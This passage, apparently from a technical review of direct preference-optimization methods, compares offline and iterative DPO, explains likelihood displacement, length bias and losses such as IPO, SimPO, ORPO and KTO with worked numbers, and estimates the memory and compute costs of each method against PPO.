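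Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy doesn't predict quality doesn't contradict this view, because they measured how well the policies ranked fixed pairs. Swamy and colleagues' argument concerns a separate judge that ranks new responses. Consistent with this argument, Tang and colleagues' preference model was more accurate on the online samples than any of their policies.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the judge alone. They compared offline and iterative DPO, starting both from the same single-turn conversations in the Helpful and Harmless dataset and treating a larger reward model's preferences as the ground truth. They then built an intermediate method, DP3O, which trains a reward model but never samples from the policy. The reward model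 replaces the all-or-nothing label on each existing pair with a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being preferred, and the developer weights this estimate and the original label equally. The target is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which reflects uncertainty that a single label per pair can't express. Unlike DPO, DP3O stops widening the gap between the two responses when the implicit rewards give the chosen response an 85% chance, and narrows the gap if they give it a higher one.

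With Pythia 2.8B, the average win rate against the SFT model and the dataset's chosen responses was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. The separate reward model in DP3O thus closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without new responses. Results were worse when another DPO policy supplied the probabilities instead of the reward model, so the benefit does not come only from softer labels. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the fresh samples, although iterative DPO also used its reward model to pick the best and worst of eight responses.

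Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that may explain why the reward model judges responses more accurately than the DPO policy. They flipped preference labels at random and trained both kinds of model on them. The policy could memorise all the labels, while the reward model stayed at chance. DPO computes a policy's preferences from the probabilities of every token in the response, which gives the policy many more ways to fit noise than the reward model's single output does.

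### How fresh the samples need to be

Sampling at every step takes the most computation, and it may be unnecessary. Tang and colleagues shuffled their saved online data to different degrees, and the results deteriorated only with heavier shuffling. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the samples directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and tested different intervals for updating the copy of the model that writes the responses.

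All their offline runs used the starting model's own responses, so they correspond to sampling pairs from one's own model rather than borrowing them. For mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. For general requests from ChatGPT users, an openly available reward model picked the best and worst responses. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

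| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, samples from the starting model only | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new copy every 5 steps | – | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, new copy every step | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
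| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

The offline and online runs used the same judge, so fresh samples must have a benefit of their own, at least when the judge is good. DPO on fresh samples also did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from the samples rather than the loss.

On mathematics, training on samples up to 100 steps old worked as well as training on new ones, within the margin of error. On general requests, refreshing the samples every 100 steps made training unstable, while refreshing every 10 steps matched full online training on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard. Longer intervals save time because separate machines can generate and score many responses in parallel without waiting for each update. The results come from only one starting model, so they are limited evidence for choosing an interval, but they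 suggest that refreshing regularly matters more than refreshing at every step.

Fresh samples also caused new problems with response length. In online runs that kept the original reference model, responses to mathematics problems collapsed to very short ones, and the reward fell. Responses to general requests grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore corrected for length when they chose which saved version of the model to test. A model trained offline can also learn to prefer length, but its longer responses aren't scored by the reward model and fed back into training.

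### When fixed pairs are the better choice

A learned judge is only useful if it is accurate on the policy's new responses, and its errors can build up over repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the labels in the original data. With 30% reversed, three rounds of iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, but DP3O on fixed responses did best at 59.6%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO fell to 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and got worse with each round. Few developers will see a drop this large, because labels that bad are close to random, but the result shows the risk of training a policy with a judge that is barely better than guessing.

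Using fresh samples adds substantial time even when it works. In the same experiments, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterative DPO 2.67. Iterative DPO also did worse than offline DPO after its first two rounds and moved ahead only in the third, so a developer who stopped early would have spent more time to get a worse model. A fixed dataset makes it quick to repeat a run with other settings and lets researchers compare two losses on the same pairs.

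Fixed datasets also suit human labelling. Han and colleagues note that developers often assemble comparisons in batches before sending them to annotators, because coordinating the work is expensive. A developer with good annotators but no reliable reward model can sample from the starting model once, have people label the most informative pairs and train offline. This keeps the responses close to the policy at the start of training, the data property that most helped Tang and colleagues' offline runs, and the policy learns directly from the annotators' labels.

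## Faults of direct training, their signs and remedies

DPO training can go wrong even when the preference pairs are good. The loss depends only on how far the policy has moved the two responses of each pair apart, so it can keep falling while the policy's output gets worse. Researchers have proposed dozens of modified losses in response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups this work by data, learning framework, constraint on the policy and the model property concerned, such as a bias towards length. The best-known losses each address a particular fault, and the pair from the earlier examples can be used to compare them. Its chosen response has 40 tokens and a log-likelihood of −40 under the reference model, and its rejected response has 20 tokens and a log-likelihood of −38.

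### The chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose training moves the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from −40 and −38 to −45 and −60. The chosen response has lost 5 and the rejected one 22, so the changes differ by 17. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.168, even though the policy is now about 148 times less likely to write the chosen response than before training. Moving the pair to −38 and −53 would have given the same loss and made the chosen response about seven times more likely.

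The average log-likelihood of the chosen responses can fall during training even as the loss decreases, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and harmful if they are worse.

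Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to rule out explanations that depend on long responses or large datasets. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause lies in how a language model scores a possible next token. It multiplies an internal vector, which represents the text so far, by the token's output vector. To favor the chosen token over the rejected one, DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels what their vectors share, including much of what made the chosen token likely. Any other token whose output vector points in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

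Suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). Moving the internal vector three units in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and raises the score of "Yes" by 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.003 |
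| "Yes" (in no pair) | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DPO loss, beta = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.554 |

The loss has improved, but the most likely answer is now the opposite of the chosen one.

With longer responses, the similarity of the model's internal vectors across the two texts also matters. Razin and colleagues turned this similarity into a score for each pair and trained models on sets of 512 pairs grouped by score. The chosen responses lost more likelihood in sets with higher scores and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits between the two texts, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the loss.

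Their most worrying result concerns safety. They sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 2B, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models generated these pairs themselves, so on-policy data does not prevent this failure. It may even make it worse, because two samples from one model are often alike.

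The lost probability can also go to malformed output. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to answer requests such as "make it warmer" with a pair of coordinates that adjusts a loudspeaker. With betas from 0.1 to 1, DPO's output had the correct format 0% to 98% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% for GRPO, which penalised each invalid answer during training. Raising beta steadily helped the smaller model, but the larger one rose from 0% to 69% and then fell to 10%. DPO may have failed to teach the format in some of these cases rather than destroyed it, since the comparison also lists 0% at a beta of 0, where the DPO loss is constant and trains nothing.

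A developer can detect displacement by plotting the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses separately. In *ACPO*'s (2026) vision-language experiment, the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then sank to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, but nearly all of the gap between the two rewards came from pushing the rejected responses down. An early fall tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss that strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a chosen response loses probability, the figure was 4.21%.

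A falling likelihood curve doesn't prove harm, however. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO. Most tokens' log-likelihoods had changed by less than 2.5, but the worst token in a response had typically dropped by about 10. One such token can lower the likelihood of a whole response. In a 40-token response, if the other 39 tokens each gain 0.1, the total still falls by 6.1. The policy may then avoid one particular word and otherwise write much as people preferred. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, found that the likelihood of expert recordings sometimes rose while a model's speech became harder to understand, and sometimes fell while it became clearer. A fall is less likely to be harmless in mathematics. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for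 LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses to a problem are correct, and several groups have found that DPO tends to lower performance there.

### Adding an imitation term, and ORPO

The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − lambda × average log P(chosen),

where the average is over the response's tokens and lambda sets the weight. This is the same idea as SLiC-HF's imitation term. With a lambda of 0.5, the pair at −45 and −60 has a loss of 0.730, and the pair at −38 and −53 has 0.643, so the loss now distinguishes the two outcomes.

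In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more. The researchers divided the scores by length first because the raw score tends to be higher for pairs with a long rejected response, and removing those pairs would have left a dataset that favours long answers.

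For general assistants, the term can do a lot of harm. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change in accuracy on seven knowledge and reasoning tests. Their remedy, N-DPO, uses per-token averages and penalises any change in the combined likelihood of the two responses, instead of always raising the likelihood of the chosen one.

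| | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Llama 3.1 8B: tests | Mistral 7B: win rate | Mistral 7B: tests | OLMo 7B: win rate | OLMo 7B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | – | 18.2% | – | 4.5% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 | 23.7% | −2.8 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.1% | +0.5 | 20.1% | +3.9 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 | 25.5% | −1.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |

The SFT term protected test scores on two of the three models but lowered the win rate on all three compared with DPO, and on Llama it did far worse than no training. A likely reason is that the term trains the policy to imitate the dataset's chosen responses, which were written by other models and may be worse than what Llama 3.1 already produced. The result is stronger evidence against using a strong SFT term on other models' responses than against the term in general.

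A model can lose other abilities even when training holds the chosen responses steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using DPO with per-token averages and an SFT term. Over eight runs, the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed flat, and the falling reward of the rejected responses accounted for more than 96% of the growing gap between the two. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points at extracting fields from a text and by 3.52 at writing structured commands, but by 30 on a task that required one of five short labels. None of the training pairs contained these labels, and most favoured long analytical answers. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, which may have limited the damage or, by training the model to imitate the long answers, contributed to it.

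Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) builds the whole method around the imitation term. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from an observation about SFT: when they trained a small model only on the chosen replies of the Helpful and Harmless data, the rejected replies became more likely too. They therefore added a mild penalty on the rejected response to ordinary SFT:

loss = −average log P(chosen) − lambda × log sigmoid(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

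Compared with DPO, ORPO removes the reference model, beta and the separate SFT stage, and adds an imitation loss and the odds of each response. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is e raised to the response's average log-likelihood per token. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO also normalises by length. In the example pair, p starts at 0.37 for the chosen response and 0.15 for the rejected one. With a lambda of 0.1, moving their log-likelihoods to −45 and −60 raises the ORPO loss from 1.03 to 1.14, so training would work against this change.

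Hong and colleagues' first results for ORPO were strong, but their baselines were weak. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO, compared with 0.78% after SFT and DPO. Their SFT and DPO run on Llama 2 7B produced output that they could not evaluate, which suggests a failed run rather than a limit of DPO.

### Responses grow longer

DPO's implicit reward adds up the changes at every token, so small shifts have a larger effect on longer responses. If training raises the log-likelihood of typical tokens by 0.02, a 300-token response gains 6 and a 100-token response gains 2. If people usually chose the longer response, the policy can lower the loss by slightly favouring whatever long responses have in common, such as a later end marker, without learning what made them better. In most of Yuan's pairs, for example, the chosen response had about 200 words and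 the rejected one about 90. Yuan normalised by length because a model could otherwise have ranked those pairs correctly on length alone.

The clearest sign is the average length of sampled responses. Another is a gap between raw and length-controlled win rates, though this can mislead in either direction. In Im and colleagues' runs, DPO lowered Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 24.2% but raised its length-controlled win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%.

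Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each change by the number of tokens:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (average change in log P(chosen) − average change in log P(rejected))).

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) goes further and drops the reference model:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (average log P(chosen) − average log P(rejected)) − gamma).

Gamma is the target margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one, so ranking the pair correctly isn't enough. The formula has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far it moves.

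SimPO and length-normalised DPO both need a larger beta than DPO for the same effect, because averages are much smaller in magnitude than sums. Under SimPO, as under RRHF, the example pair, with averages of −1.0 and −1.9, is correctly ordered from the outset. With a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1, SimPO's loss therefore starts at 0.371. Length-normalised DPO starts at 0.693, like every loss of this form that measures change from the reference model.

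Neither version prevents displacement. In Im and colleagues' experiments, chosen responses lost likelihood under both SimPO and DPO. Dividing by length can even encourage displacement when the rejected response is shorter, because each unit of log-likelihood it loses then counts for more. Normalisation also cannot remove a preference for length from the labels. If the judges favoured long answers for their own sake, the policy will still learn that preference from the pairs, and only better labels or a length-balanced dataset will help.

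### Labels look certain

Because most pairs have a single label, DPO never stops widening the gap. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed along with their analysis of this problem, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (change in log P(chosen) − change in log P(rejected) − 1/(2 × beta))².

IPO removes DPO's sigmoid and adds a fixed target, which is 5 when beta is 0.1. The pair starts with a loss of 25, which drops to 1 when the log-likelihoods reach −39 and −43, where their changes differ by 6. That difference is slightly above the target, so IPO reduces it. At −45 and −60 the loss is 144. DPO would still increase the difference at both points.

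The target also shrinks when judges disagree. If 80% prefer the chosen response, the average IPO loss is lowest at a difference of 3 (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the full target), compared with 13.9 for DPO.

Developers need to check how a program defines beta, because the same setting can mean different things in different programs. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a target of 1/beta instead of 1/(2 beta), which doubles the target for the same beta.

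The sign of this fault is a gap between the implicit rewards that grows steadily on the training pairs but not on held-out ones. IPO limits the gap but does not control the level of the likelihoods. For example, log-likelihoods of −45 and −48 meet the target of 5 exactly, though both responses have become less likely. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well. A squared loss also sets the same target for a narrow preference and an obvious one when each has a single label.

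### Quality peaks and then falls

PPO can exploit the errors of its reward model. Direct training has no separate reward model, but the policy still defines an implicit one. Further training can make this implicit model fit the preference pairs better while the policy's own responses get worse. The resulting rise and fall in quality resembles the curve that Gao and colleagues measured under PPO. Tang and colleagues' offline runs with IPO also peaked and then declined, so a bounded target doesn't prevent the decline.

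Beta does less to keep the policy close to the reference model than its role in the derivation suggests. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO applies the KL constraint only at the optimum of its loss, while PPO applies it throughout training.

A low beta still makes matters worse. In Vu and colleagues' speech experiment, the starting model had a word error rate of 3.87%, as measured by a speech recogniser. DPO raised it to 4.59% with a beta of 0.1 and to 29.78% with a beta of 0.01. On a second test set, the same reduction in beta raised the rate from 6.33% to 63.02%. Models trained with two other losses, which act on the chosen and rejected responses separately, had error rates between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings.

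Neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy on the dataset indicates that the peak is near. As with PPO, the simplest remedy is early stopping, which means judging samples from saved versions of the policy and keeping the best one. This requires frequent checks and brings back the judge that direct training was supposed to avoid. In Yuan's runs, most of the damage to the labelling task, including a temporary burst of malformed answers, occurred while the gap was between 1 and 3, before it reached about 7. A test at the end of training would have shown the loss in accuracy but not when to stop.

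Another remedy restores the missing penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), whose loss is

loss = DPO loss on the fixed pairs + lambda × KL divergence on fresh samples.

The policy has to generate text during training, but nobody has to judge it, because computing the KL divergence requires only the two models' likelihoods. In the earlier runaway-policy example, this term would reflect the shift of 90% of the output to a response outside the pairs.

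### Feedback comes without pairs

DPO can't use unpaired feedback, though this is a limit of the data rather than a failure of training. Product users seldom compare two answers to the same question. More often they approve or reject the one they got. Stylianou and colleagues had about 90,000 records of whether listeners thought a sound adjustment did what the prompt asked, and they had to build an artificial map of preferences before they could form pairs for DPO.

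Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from such labels directly. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Raheja and Pochhi give the general form, a weighted loss on good responses plus a weighted loss on bad ones. In the standard version these are

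good response: weight × (1 − sigmoid(beta × (change in log P − baseline))),

bad response: weight × (1 − sigmoid(beta × (baseline − change in log P))).

KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward but compares it to a baseline instead of comparing two responses within a pair. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. KTO also adds two weights, which the developer can set to balance a dataset with many more approvals than rejections.

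KTO has separate loss terms for good and bad responses, which gives it some resistance to displacement. With a beta of 0.1, equal weights of 1 and a baseline of 0, if a good response's log-probability falls from −40 to −45, its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The total loss can still fall if the bad response's log-probability drops far enough. KTO also loses information by not comparing responses to the same prompt. Such responses share the prompt's difficulty, so comparing them cancels it out, while an isolated rejection may only mean that the question was hard.

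The following table shows the results of applying all of these losses to the example pair. For KTO, the pair's responses are treated as one good and one bad example. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Start: −40 and −38 | Chosen rises: −38 and −53 | Both fall: −45 and −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| DPO with SFT term, lambda = 0.5 | 1.193 | 0.643 | 0.730 |
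| ORPO, lambda = 0.1 | 1.026 | 0.961 | 1.135 |
| Length-normalised DPO, beta = 2 | 0.693 | 0.184 | 0.133 |
| SimPO, beta = 2, gamma = 1 | 0.371 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| IPO, beta = 0.1 | 25 | 144 | 144 |
| KTO, beta = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.722 |

Only the losses with a separate term for the chosen response are lower for the outcome in which that response's probability rises. The two length-normalised losses are lower for the outcome in which both responses' probabilities fall, because the rejected response in this pair is shorter.

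### Does the choice of loss matter?

Papers that introduce a loss usually test it with their own models, data and settings, so their results are hard to compare. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li ran many of these losses in a single program on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems with 1,319 test questions. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training questions, while SFT used the reference solutions. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs where Li measured it.

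| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.16% | 75.82% | – |
| SFT | 54.36% ± 0.59 | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| IPO | 52.24% ± 0.22 | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO | 51.15% ± 1.77 | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| DPO | 49.08% ± 0.61 | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| SimPO | 38.67% ± 1.78 | 85.82% | 80.97% |

Among these methods, SFT did best and SimPO worst at 1.5 billion parameters, while SimPO did best and SFT worst at 7 billion. IPO stayed ahead of KTO at both sizes, so Li overstates the change by calling it a complete inversion. A version of GRPO beat all of them at the smaller size, with 58.00%, but Li didn't run it on the larger model.

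The results at 7 billion parameters are less certain than they look, because a software fault kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed. Repeated runs were therefore identical and gave no measure of variance. After correcting the fault, Li repeated the experiments at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, which produced the deviations in the table, and ran a few at 3 billion. At 3 billion, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is smaller than that difference.

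The scoring rule matters as much as the seeds. Li's main results use a strict rule that counts an answer only if it has the expected format, and SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters. Under a lenient rule that accepted correct numbers in any format, DPO came first and SimPO dropped almost to the level of SFT, so SimPO's lead came mostly from formatting. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.69% with strict scoring and 62.93% with lenient scoring. SFT raised the strict score to 18.04% but lowered the lenient one to 44.28%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the lenient score even more.

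Li's settings, a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5, may also have hurt SimPO's results. They require the two responses' average log-likelihoods to differ by 5, a factor of about 148 per token, before a pair's weight falls to one half. Training therefore hardly eases its pressure on rejected responses. However, SimPO got the top strict score at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so they can't fully explain its results.

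Li also compared 20 losses of the DPO family at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed real gains of a few points. Replacing DPO's loss with a hinge changed the average by only 0.1 points.

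The choice of method made almost no difference on tasks outside the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by at most 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. A similar comparison on general reasoning tests gave a spread of 0.47 points.

The study covers one model family and no human preferences, so it can't show which loss is best for summaries or dialogue. Im and colleagues' results suggest that rankings are unstable there too. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO with Llama (26.7% against 21.7%) and Mistral (26.3% against 23.7%), but lost with OLMo (5.2% against 9.0%), the weakest of the three starting models. A sensible default is to use plain DPO, switch to a modified loss only when the run shows the fault that loss addresses, and compare the losses again at the model size the developer intends to use.

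### What to monitor

A developer can catch most of these faults early by tracking a few quantities during training:

- The log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses, plotted separately on held-out pairs. If the chosen curve falls, read samples before changing the loss.
- The gap between implicit rewards on training and held-out pairs. If only the training gap grows, stop earlier, raise beta or try IPO.
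- The average length of sampled responses, and the win rate among responses of similar length.
- The share of samples with a valid format and an end marker, and the refusal rate on unsafe prompts.
- The win rate of fresh samples from several saved versions, according to a judge that played no part in training.
- Accuracy on a few tasks that the preference pairs don't cover.
- The spread between at least two or three seeds, after checking that the seeds really produce different runs.

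## Memory, compute and tuning effort

How much memory and time a direct loss saves over PPO depends on factors such as the size of the value network, the number of responses PPO samples and the number of trial runs each method needs. Comparisons of the methods often omit these details.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Most of the memory goes on the bookkeeping of training, not on the model's parameters. In mixed-precision training, the program does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter, because rounding would otherwise swallow small updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, adds two 32-bit running averages, one of the parameter's gradient and one of the squared gradient. A trained parameter therefore takes

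2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (Adam's averages) = 16 bytes,

while a frozen parameter takes only 2. With 7 billion parameters, a trained network needs 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB. PPO trains the policy and the value network and keeps the reward and reference models frozen, so it needs

2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB.

DPO needs memory for only the policy and the reference model, which comes to 112 + 14 = 126 GB. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can run it over all the pairs once, store its two log-likelihoods per pair and unload it, which leaves 112 GB. Lambert recommends this in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course and puts the saving in peak memory at about 50%. That figure matches the parameters alone, which drop from 28 GB to 14 GB. With gradients and optimizer state included, the saving is 11%.

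The table applies the same rule to other set-ups.

| Set-up | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with four separate networks | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| PPO with one network for policy and value | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference likelihoods | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
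| SLiC-HF, SimPO or ORPO | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |

PPO uses 126 GB more memory than DPO, and the value network accounts for 112 GB of that difference. GRPO removes the value network, which reduces the difference to 14 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this removal among GRPO's main attractions.

The table assumes that all the networks are the same size and stay loaded together. PPO needs less extra memory if the reward model and value network are smaller than the policy. For a policy of 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest InstructGPT model, DPO would need 3,150 GB. PPO with a reward model and a value network of 6 billion parameters each would need 3,258 GB, 3% more.

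Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces memory use by freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices, called adapters. With 40 million adapter parameters, the trained part of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes 0.64 GB. DPO then fits in about 14.6 GB, because switching the adapters off turns the policy back into the reference model. PPO needs about 57 GB if each network has its own copy of the original parameters. If the value network and the reward model are also adapters on the same frozen model, one copy serves all four networks and the total is about 15.4 GB. The drawbacks are that the program has to switch adapters between steps and that the adapters limit how much the policy can change.

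All these figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that a program stores to compute gradients. DPO stores them for both responses in a pair, so it needs about twice as much activation memory as SFT on the same number of prompts. Many programs reduce this memory with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes most activations instead of storing them. PPO also has to store attention keys and values for every token while it samples. A 7-billion-parameter model with Llama 2's architecture needs about half a megabyte per token for these, so 64 texts of 550 tokens each, prompt included, take about 18 GB. The program can free that space before it updates the policy.

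PPO's 252 GB requires at least four 80 GB graphics cards, and either version of DPO requires at least two. Storing the reference likelihoods therefore doesn't reduce the number of cards needed here, but it leaves more memory for long responses.

### The accounting in the SLiC-HF paper

Zhao and colleagues made an early comparison of memory and compute, using p for the number of parameters in the policy. Their PPO column describes the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, who used four networks of the same size.

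| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional models | Reward, value, SFT | Ranking | None |
| Sampled responses | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Responses the program can sample in parallel | One batch | Whole training set | – |
| Responses it can score in parallel | One batch | Whole training set | – |
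| Reuse of the encoded prompt | No | Yes | – |

The four-to-one memory ratio counts only parameters. Including gradients and optimizer state lowers it to 2.25 to one (252 GB against 112 GB).

Sample-and-rank needs almost as many samples as PPO but involves less waiting. Eight summaries for each of the 117,000 training posts come to about 936,000, somewhat more than the table gives and close to PPO's million. With batches of 512, PPO needs about 1,950 rounds of sampling, and each round has to wait for the previous update. Sample-and-rank draws all its samples from the unchanged SFT model, so a developer with enough machines can generate them at the same time. It can also encode each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries, which helps because the posts are much longer than the summaries.

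The table's largest omission is the training and use of the ranking model, which had 11 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the 770-million-parameter policy. By the 16-byte rule, training the ranking model takes 176 GB of memory, compared with about 12 GB for the policy. The tournaments then require seven comparisons per post, or about 819,000 in all. A network does roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads and 6 for each token it trains on, so ranking a pair once with the ranking model takes nearly five times as much arithmetic as training the policy on it once.

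The table also leaves out training the reward model that PPO needs, and using the ranking model to decide when to stop training the direct version. Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO, which they considered hard to implement and tune correctly. Instead, they compared their summaries with ones that OpenAI had published. Their table therefore gives estimates of relative memory and compute use, not measured run times.

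### Why run times differ

A rough count of passes through the network explains most of the differences in compute between direct losses. If a forward pass over one response takes 1 unit of compute and the backward pass that computes the gradients takes 2, SFT takes 3 units per response. DPO takes 8 units per pair, 6 to train on the two responses and 2 to run the reference model over them. SimPO has no reference model, so it takes 6. SLiC-HF also avoids the reference model, but its imitation term adds a third text, which brings the total to 9 unless the imitation target is the chosen response. SLiC-HF therefore uses less memory than DPO but is not necessarily faster.

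Two sets of measurements fit this count well. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), training with adapters on one Nvidia H100 GPU took about 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO, a ratio of 3.0 compared with the 2.7 expected from the count. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), training Llama 3 8B Instruct on four older A100 GPUs took 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO. SimPO therefore took 27% less time, close to the 25% expected from the count.

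PPO uses more compute per response than DPO and usually processes more responses. The policy generates each response and the reward, value and reference models process it, which takes at least 4 units of compute. Four training passes through both the policy and value networks, at 3 units each, add 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, for a total of 28. The million responses used in the TL;DR pipelines therefore require 28 million units. One DPO pass over the 64,832 TL;DR comparisons takes about 0.5 million, so PPO uses about 54 times as much compute. A developer can narrow that gap by sampling fewer responses for PPO or making more DPO passes over the pairs. Sampling also takes longer than its share of the arithmetic suggests, because a model generates one token at a time, which leaves much of the processor idle.

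### Measured run times

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) contains the most recent comparison on equal hardware, with all runs on the same four H100s. The paper proposes a method that trains on fixed pairs and on the policy's own responses in the same stage. It reports that method's resource use and the percentage differences from the others, which determine the remaining figures. The PPO and GRPO figures include training the reward model.

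| Method | GPU-hours | Relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | about 18.7 | 1.0 |
| Ultra-DPO | 27.88 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | about 30.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO | about 58.1 | 3.1 |

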